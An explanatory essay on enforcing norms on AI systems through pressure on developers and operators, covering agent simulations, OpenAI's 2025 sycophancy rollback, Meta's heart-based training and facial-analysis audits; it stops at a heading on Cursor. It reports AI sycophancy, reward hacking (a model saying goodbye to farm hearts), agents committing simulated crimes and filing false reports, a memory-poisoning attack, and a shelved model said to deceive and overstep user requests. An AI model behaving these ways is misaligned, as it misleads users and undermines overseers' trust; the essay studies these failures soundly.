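# How sanctions on developers, operators and platforms enforce norms on AI systems

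## How a penalty on a company or person can change what an AI system does

People enforce social norms partly by objecting when someone breaks them. AI systems also break norms, but an objection addressed to the system rarely has a lasting effect on it. People therefore put most of the pressure on the companies and individuals who build, run or host the system, hoping they will change what it does.

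A passenger who plays music aloud in a quiet train carriage can stop as soon as someone asks him to. He probably feels some embarrassment, and he may well remember the request on his next journey. Now suppose that the chatbot on the railway's website gives a sneering reply to a customer who asks about a late train. If the customer objects, the chatbot will very likely apologize. But the next customer opens a new conversation with the same model under the same instructions, and the same question may bring the same sneering reply. Anyone who wants the sneering to stop has to complain to the railway, post a screenshot where its managers will see it, or go to the firm that trained the model.

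A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, whose breach others are entitled to sanction. A sanction is a cost or an expression of disapproval that people impose because of the breach. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, divide the informal ones into confrontation, gossip and ostracism. The request in the carriage was a face-to-face sanction, since it went directly to the person who broke the norm. An indirect sanction lands on a developer, operator or platform and aims to change what an AI system does. (Psychologists also speak of "indirect punishment", by which they mean gossip and avoidance. There the cost still falls on the offender.)

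The developer is the organisation that trains a model and controls its later versions. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and sets its instructions and tools, in this case the railway. A platform is a service on which AI systems act or publish, such as a social network, a code host, a shop or a bank. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the operator.

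### Why the system itself is a poor addressee

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Ordinary use, including a rebuke in a conversation, does not change them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) build a general argument on this in *Dissociative Identity*. They point out that sanctions work on people because a person persists over time, remembers what happened, finds disgrace painful and cannot easily start again as someone else. AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue goals, do not reliably have any of these properties.

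An objection affects a model only while it remains in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next reply. That is why the railway's chatbot can apologise and then behave for the rest of the chat. Some operators add an external memory, which stores notes and feeds them back to the model later, but the operator can wipe or edit the notes, and outsiders can tamper with them. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries. They also propose a thought experiment called a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has served a punishment. The agent may well produce apologies and promises to improve, but these disappear at the next reset.

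AI systems are also hard to sanction directly because they are easy to copy. The same model can serve millions of conversations at once, and a rebuke in one has no effect on the others. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation can start an identical one under a new name in seconds. In a survey of 3,559 people that Hu and colleagues cite, respondents wanted to punish AI systems but recognised that punishment would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

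These are reasons to doubt that rebuking a running copy works, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that changing the system from outside does. The same features that make a rebuke ineffective make a repair easier. An operator who rewrites the instructions, or a developer who replaces the weights, changes every copy that depends on them at once, which nobody can do to a population of train passengers.

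### Sanctioning agents directly

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, November 2026) tested sanctions on the agents themselves. Its simulated town had ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. Every game hour, each agent took a turn in which it could talk, work, vote or use one of four "crime" tools: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Punching or intimidating someone raised an agent's "Influence", which set its wages. In the part of the study that tested sanctions most fairly, a victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and a proven report immediately penalised the offender.

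Over ten runs of two game days each, the town imposed 57 sanctions. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of them and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next offence was one game hour, or one turn. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, and seven of the other eight came so late in a run that they left little time for one.

This is a narrow test. Anchor's profile, the text that gave the agent its character, told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a drawback. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so by the researchers' own rough estimate offenders still gained more than they lost, and an agent weighing only gains and losses would also have had reason to continue. The other nine agents do seem somewhat responsive, committing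 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record made proof certain. However, their prompts also announced this certainty, and the announcement alone may have caused the drop. Two of the researchers designed the record system, which is a reason for some caution, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that "a sanction that does not change the prompt may not change the behaviour". That seems right for Anchor. A person put those lines into Anchor's profile and could probably have ended most of the crime by deleting them, so a sanction on that person could have worked.

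Ye and Steinhardt (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*: well-designed penalties can shape how a group of agents behaves. They put equal numbers of norm-abiding and norm-breaking agents into three simulated settings: product marketing on social media, rival chatbot services, and a shared fishery. Any agent could report another, and at first a single report was enough to remove an agent for the rest of the simulation. The norm-breakers responded by filing false reports against honest rivals, and in the marketing and chatbot settings the honest agents were removed nearly as fast as the norm-breakers. Some of the norm-breakers had not been told to cheat, but ran on models that the researchers had trained on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice.

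The remedy was to check reports and keep a reliability score for every reporter. The score is (2 + v) / (3 + v + p), where v counts the agent's reports that held up and p is a penalty for false ones. The first false report adds k to p, the second adds 2k, and so on. With k = 3, an agent that has never filed an accurate report starts at 2/3, drops to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. Reports from agents with low scores carry little weight, so an agent cannot restore its standing by mixing true reports with false ones. This design came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and adversary that Ye and Steinhardt tried. They report that their best mechanism wrongly removed honest agents at half the rate of the crude rule while catching the same share of norm-breakers.

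Removal "shaped" the population only by taking offenders out of it, and the removed agents learned nothing. The population improved because the offenders were gone and the simulation gave them no way to return under another name, which Hu and colleagues think would be very easy in practice. The two simulations do not really conflict, because Ye and Steinhardt's norm-breakers lost their place, while Anchor kept both its instructions and its place in the town and went on as before. Outside a simulation, a company or a person has to rewrite an agent's instructions or shut it out.

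### The six steps of an indirect sanction

Before a complaint can change the railway's chatbot, six things have to happen in order: detection, attribution, pressure, decision, technical change and deployment.

Detection means that somebody notices the breach. The customer will almost certainly notice a sneer, but a private chat has no bystanders, and many breaches look like ordinary text until someone checks them. Someone who notices a breach may still not report it. In the simulated town, most crimes went unreported even when filing a report no longer required a walk to the police station.

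Attribution traces an AI system's conduct to a party that can change it. A customer on the railway's website can see the operator's name at the top of the page, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the railway's instructions or in the underlying model. Hu and colleagues add that an agent's name does not identify its components, because an operator can change the model, prompt or tools without notice, and one named agent may use several models. In other cases the operator may be impossible to find, as with an AI agent that attacked a software maintainer.

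Pressure is whatever makes the breach harmful to the company, such as bad publicity, departing customers, a ban, a fine or a lawsuit. A decision to change the system follows only if someone with authority concludes that changing it is better than leaving it alone, which depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The railway might well settle for a voucher and an apology, which would close the complaint but leave the chatbot unchanged.

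If the railway decides to act, its engineers or its supplier must find a technical change that removes the sneer without introducing another fault. They must then deploy the change to the copies people use. This is quick for a chatbot on one website, but it can be impossible for a model whose weights anyone may download, because people who already have the old weights can keep running them.

The risk of failure accumulates across the steps. If each step had a 90% chance of succeeding, given success in the steps before it, the whole chain would succeed about 53% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure would be 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, since some steps will be almost certain to succeed and others almost certain to fail. In the train carriage, by contrast, the neighbour immediately sees the breach and who committed it, and the remaining steps happen inside one person's head.

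### What a company can change

The technical step can range from editing a sentence to training a new model. The times below are rough estimates of the engineering work and exclude the time a company takes to decide.

| Change | What it does | Who controls it | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt edit | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation | The operator | Minutes to hours |
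| Filter | Blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions from outside the model | The operator or developer; a platform for what it carries | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier |
| Rollback | Replaces the deployed model with an earlier version | The developer; an operator if the earlier version is still on offer | Hours to days |
| Retraining | Alters the weights | The developer, or an operator that trains its own copy | Weeks to months |
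| Withdrawal | Takes the system or one of its features out of use | The operator or developer; a platform can bar it from its own service | Minutes to days |

Editing the system prompt is the cheapest fix, and it can change a model's output considerably. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that changing a model's assigned persona can by itself make its output up to six times as toxic, so removing a bad line from a prompt may matter as much as adding a good one. But models sometimes don't follow their prompts.

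A filter can block actions without the model's cooperation, but it blocks only those its designers anticipated and doesn't change the model's disposition to attempt them. In the first two studies of the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a rule outside the model that refused all four crime tools. No crimes took place in eight runs, but the rule refused 124 attempts, 109 of them from Anchor. In another run, where the rule permitted a small quota of intimidation, the agents used up the quota and then turned to punching.

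A rollback works well when the latest version introduced the fault, but it also removes that version's improvements. It does not fix a fault that the older model shares. Retraining changes the model most deeply. Developers often do it with a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and a badly chosen score can teach the model unwanted behaviour. Retraining is also not final. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that for any behaviour to which the underlying model gives some probability, a prompt exists that will bring it out. Withdrawal is certain to stop the breach on the service concerned, but it also takes the service away from all customers, including those who never encountered a breach.

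The railway's prompt edit affects the railway's customers, but a developer's retraining can unexpectedly change the products of many operators, including those that did nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues note that most of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, run on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Three measures and a human baseline

Speed is the time from the breach to a change in the system's behaviour. Reliability is how often breaches lead to a sanction, and how often sanctions lead to a lasting change. Targeting is how closely the sanction falls on the party and the behaviour at fault, sparing others. Judging indirect sanctions by these measures requires knowing how well people do on them. People are easy to overrate from laboratory games, where a large majority of players will pay to punish a cheat, because most people let a breach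 pass in public places.

The best-known field test comes from Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*. With a small team, they broke two norms a total of 300 times in the main subway station of Athens, by dropping litter and by blocking the left side of an escalator, where people walk. Passengers punished 35 of the violations, or 11.7%. They punished 19.3% of the escalator violations but only 4% of the littering, even though more people said in a survey that litter bothered them. On the escalator, passengers counted as enforcing the norm only if they insisted after the person blocking the way ignored their first request.

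Passers-by elsewhere have responded to littering in much the same way. *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern* (Fradera, 2016) describes a replication by the sociologists Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone in which people directly challenged 10% of litterings in Switzerland and 4% in New York. In *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities* (Winter and Zhang, 2018), actors threw down a coffee cup 3,249 times near metro entrances in Bonn and Cologne. Passers-by reprimanded them in 10.2% of cases, although 55.5% of the people surveyed in the same neighbourhoods had said they would speak up. People objected to noise more often. In *The Sanctioning Dilemma* (Przepiorka and Berger, 2016), a confederate played music from a phone in an open train carriage, and somebody objected in 45 of 90 cases. Music goes on until someone stops it, which gives the other passengers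 both a motive and the time to object.

*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) found that about 15% of onlookers at Cologne's two main stations objected to littering, whether the litter was a paper cup or a large bag of rubbish. Among survey respondents who said the litter would bother them but they would keep quiet, 60% gave fear of retaliation as the reason, and this fear was more common for the larger mess. A customer who writes to a railway to complain has much less to fear, so indirect sanctions may have an advantage here.

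People speak up more readily among those they know. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch adults each day for two weeks about breaches they had encountered. The participants confronted the offender in 35.4% of cases, and in 42.6% when they were physically present. They told someone else about the breach in 44.1% of cases and avoided the offender in 34.8%. These rates are well above those from the stations, partly because many of the offenders were relatives, friends or colleagues, and partly because participants reported only breaches they had noticed and thought wrong. They were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victim or had more power than the offender, and less likely when the breach seemed more immoral.

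The first half of reliability is how often a breach leads to a sanction. Among people, this ranges from about one in 25 for litter in Athens or New York to one in two for music on a train. The second half, how often a sanction leads to lasting change, is much harder to estimate, because the offenders in the staged experiments were following a script. *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi, 2024) studied recordings of everyday conversation in English and Italian, where some offenders did persist. People usually let a first offence pass or reproached it mildly, then pressed harder if the offender persisted.

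Almost no sanction is faster than one delivered face to face. Passengers who objected on the Athens escalator did so within the roughly eight seconds they had.

Passers-by target their rebukes well in one respect, since they rebuke the person who dropped the cup and don't affect anyone else, but they are not even-handed. Winter and Zhang had ethnic German actors and actors from visible minorities drop the same kind of cup in the same way. Passers-by reprimanded the ethnic Germans in 7.1% of trials and the minority actors in 15.3%.

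## OpenAI withdraws a flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI took about three days to start correcting a fault in ChatGPT and about five to remove it. That is slower than a rebuke on the Athens escalator, but quick for a product that 500 million people used every week.

The fault was sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason. The model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default since May 2024. OpenAI had developed the model and also operated ChatGPT, so users knew where to complain.

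### From rollout to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's short notice in the week of the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its much fuller account from Friday 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company had adjusted the model's default personality but did not announce the change, which it expected to be subtle. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

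Staff watched usage data and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The repairs were fairly quick, and staff spent most of the five days noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

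Neither account dates the first complaint, but it must have come by Sunday. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that many users found the model unusable. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" but also mentioned internal signals, so public complaints may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal.

When OpenAI rolled back the update to remove the flattery, users also lost its fresher training data and its changes to ChatGPT's memory. The older version may have been sycophantic too, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April.

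### How a thumbs-up came to reward flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training favours those that score well on reward signals. These signals may measure whether an answer is correct or safe, for example. The model's behaviour then depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

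The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model produces one candid answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Let *w* be the share of the total score that comes from user feedback:

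- Candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

When *w* is zero, the candid answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one. Once *w* rises above 0.375, the flattering answer scores higher, and training starts to make flattery more likely. The primary signal still favours the candid answer by the same margin, but it has less weight in the total score.

OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it calls this explanation an early assessment. Several changes that each looked beneficial alone may together have made ChatGPT too flattering. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

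A thumbs-down is a small sanction that, unlike a rebuke in the chat, can eventually change the model's weights. (Meta and Cursor have also trained systems on users' live reactions.) But it has to come from the person being flattered, who may well enjoy the flattery. Users also rate an answer within moments of reading it, but may need months to find out that a business plan it praised was bad. In its first account, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

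### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not test specifically for it before launch.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as someone asking for an opinion on a business plan.

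The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. But the tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal OpenAI had used to train the model. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a test that counts them.

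The remaining check came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its encouraging numbers and released the update, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

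The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. He is probably right, although the choice looks easier in hindsight. A company that stopped every update that made a few testers uneasy would also stop many harmless ones.

### Users bring GPT-4o back

Four months later, OpenAI faced a second backlash, this time for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some had built their work around GPT-4o.

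OpenAI gave way within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He added that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to offer older models. By 11 August the company had restored the model for paying users. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes a Reddit question session full of complaints around that time. On 12 August Altman made GPT-4o a standard option for every paying subscriber. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, he also promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again.

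*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Others objected mainly to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most ChatGPT users wanted.

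Users who selected the restored model did not always get answers from it, because ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, as its head, Nick Turley, confirmed in late September. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats this switching as part of the same dispute. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest had grown from access to the model to include changes in its behaviour and OpenAI's handling of those changes.

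On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Fortune* that some of them had begun building their own versions. OpenAI removed the model on the planned date but kept it available to software developers through its programming interface.

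### Whether the pressure enforced a norm

A norm against flattery applies even when the flattered person enjoys it. Users who complain only about flattery they dislike are expressing a preference, which may not match the norm.

In April, OpenAI removed a version of GPT-4o that users found too flattering, and in August it restored GPT-4o partly because users found its successor too cold. The two backlashes were somewhat less opposed than they seem, because the model that returned in August was not the April version, a person can consistently like warmth and dislike gushing, and many of the August complaints had nothing to do with tone.

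OpenAI tried to satisfy both groups. On 10 August Altman wrote that the company did not want AI to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile users. It then made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI did not explain how praising users' inputs differs from sycophancy. The two are hard to distinguish, and a company that hears mostly from users who want more warmth will be tempted to count some sycophancy as acceptable praise.

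Experiments suggest that users enforce this norm poorly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some talked to a version that affirmed their actions, and others to one that did not. After eight rounds, users of the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

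In such a case, the friend or partner who never receives an apology probably has the best reason to object, but that person is not in the conversation. Train passengers can hear the music that bothers them, whereas someone harmed by a sycophantic chatbot may never learn that it played any part.

People in the A/B test liked the April update, so a company that cared only about measured preferences might have kept it. OpenAI withdrew it and cited mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour when explaining why flattery matters. But it acted after the flattery had become strong enough to annoy users. It seems to me that the public pressure in April reflected a preference that happened to agree with the norm, and milder flattery might have drawn no backlash.

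The August protest did enforce a different kind of norm, about how a company should treat people who depend on its product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August but gave users 15 days' notice in February. Whether 15 days is "plenty" is debatable. By February, OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families over ChatGPT, which may have made it less willing to keep GPT-4o, though its announcement does not mention them.

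### The promise to block launches

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Its list included hallucination (confident invention of facts), deception, reliability and personality. The company also promised to act on testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good, and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Outsiders can rarely check such promises, because they don't usually hear about the launches a company blocks.

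On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. The decision was probably costly, since people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

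The 2025 promise called for this sort of decision. Deception was on the list, and OpenAI acted before the public had used the model, so nobody outside the company had to experience the fault and complain. In that respect, the decision was better than the April rollback.

The April backlash did not necessarily cause the September decision. Jain did not give flattery as a reason, and a model that acts on someone's computer without permission can do damage that a chatbot's compliments cannot. OpenAI had also become more cautious for other reasons. In August 2026 it paused some model work and introduced new safety practices after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Those concerns could explain the September decision on their own.

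### Sycophancy at other developers

Other developers could have learned from OpenAI's embarrassment without suffering one of their own. The measurements give little sign that they did.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published the clearest comparison between an older and a newer model. Its test gives the model a factual question together with a wrong suggestion from the user. One user asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, for instance, and guesses nitrogen when the answer is hydrogen. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, gives a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4. The rate for Grok 4.1 was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not.

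Almost seven months after OpenAI's rollback, its rival xAI released Grok 4.1, which was roughly three times as sycophantic as its predecessor on this test. xAI had trained the model to be less sycophantic and reported that such training helped, but evidently not enough to offset whatever had raised the rate. xAI advertised Grok 4.1 as more natural in conversation, and work on its conversational style may have had the same side effect as OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, though the model card does not identify a cause.

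By April 2026, xAI was describing a more direct remedy. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that a language model judges how serious an undesirable behaviour, such as sycophancy, is, and training reduces the reward for responses that show it. This has an advantage over thumbs-up ratings, which come from the users being flattered. The language model can still make mistakes, and xAI has to define what it should penalise.

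Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on the final version of the study, Lee (2026) reports that the models' rate was 49 percentage points higher on average, which means they endorsed the user's actions in about 88% of cases.

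The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human answers mostly reflect American norms, but a gap this large across so many companies' models is unlikely to come from one forum's standards.

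Wider research doesn't allow a reliable ranking of developers, partly because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three of them separately: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. A model can do well on one and badly on another. *PARROT* (2025) cites a benchmark whose sycophancy tests correlated at less than 0.3, where 1 would mean they ranked models identically.

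Headline rates can mislead as well. *PARROT* also summarises SycEval, a test in which a user disputes the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. SycEval found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but in most of those the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, which a user would usually welcome. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate.

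None of these studies ran the same test on many developers' models before and after April 2025. They found that sycophancy remained common and that it rose at one company, but they can't show whether the backlash made other developers more careful than they would otherwise have been.

### An earlier test of public naming

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) comes closer to answering that kind of question, because it compared companies selling facial-analysis software that had faced public criticism with others that had not. It followed up Gender Shades, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. Gender Shades tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++, that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The test used photographs of members of parliament, and all three products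 made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017. The paper did not name the companies, but the researchers named them publicly two months later. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on all three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates in per cent. The "gap" is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups defined by sex and skin colour.

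| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies the audit named released new versions within about seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, where the criticism had been strongest, dropping by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

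Public naming seems to have worked on the companies the researchers named, but it did not clearly benefit the others. The comparison has a serious gap because nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. It also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Still, the audit probably had some effect, since all three named companies promptly released new versions, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs.

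Unlike critics of sycophancy, the auditors had a fixed test with a right answer for every photograph. Companies could still present the results in a flattering way. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the classifications its software made with more than 99% confidence.

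## Training models on users' live reactions at Meta and Cursor

Many chatbots and coding tools let users react to an answer with a thumbs-up or a heart, or by accepting a suggestion. ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed how training on such reactions can go wrong, but OpenAI published few details of the process. Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor of the same name, have described their processes in much more detail.

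### How a heart becomes a change in the model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its Llama model on the hearts that people gave to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. When a user holds a finger on a message and adds a heart, Meta logs the message with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and labels it 1. A message without a heart is labeled 0.

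Engineers then clean the logs. Han and colleagues did little filtering, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter process for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta removes unsafe material and anything that identifies a person, thins out near-identical prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the sample.

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, which is too few to use directly. Meta therefore trained a second, smaller model to predict the probability that a user would give a particular message a heart. This model can score answers that no user has read. Engineers trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give it enough of them to learn from.

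In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes four answers to a prompt, a reward model such as the heart predictor scores them, and training makes the best one more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from changing too much from its starting point. Meta repeated this for about 10,000 steps, which took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

Finally, the company tests the new model on prepared prompts and on a random group of live users, and releases it if the results are good. For the AI characters, the live test lasted a week and usually covered 10% of traffic. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025.

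### The weight on hearts

Meta did not train on hearts alone. It also rewarded helpfulness and safety, using models that had learned from the judgements of trained annotators. In simplified form, the score for an answer is:

score = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × hearts

Here "hearts" is the heart predictor's score and *w* is its weight. Han and colleagues held the other two weights fixed and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for *w*. They ran the three objectives as separate tasks on different prompts, so no single answer received this exact sum, but the trade-off is similar.

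In a made-up example, a user tells the chatbot that her landlord has kept her deposit. The chatbot could answer by asking what her contract says and suggesting a next step, or by sympathising, wishing her a lovely evening and saying goodbye.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and next step | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
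| Warm farewell | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The farewell overtakes the useful answer once *w* passes about 0.23.

### Meta's live tests

Meta gave the three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness column comes from tests on prepared prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
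| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The moderate version's gain is about 97 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

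Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that training raises the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

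Rewarding hearts also worked against a norm Meta wanted to keep, that models should refuse some requests. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the predictor gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering the data barely helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

The team behind Meta's AI characters built predictors for several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user kept chatting, but judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so training on thumbs-ups would have encouraged sycophancy. Users also tended to ignore clarifying questions and reward the final answer, so the thumbs predictors learned to score long answers above clarifying questions.

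Another warning sign came with the twelfth version of the characters, which Meta's reward model rated above the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now keep such win rates below 65% and use predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, while the main reward comes from annotators' preferences. These changes are sensible, but Meta still judges success by engagement, which can rise for reasons that are bad for users.

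### Cursor's five-hour cycle

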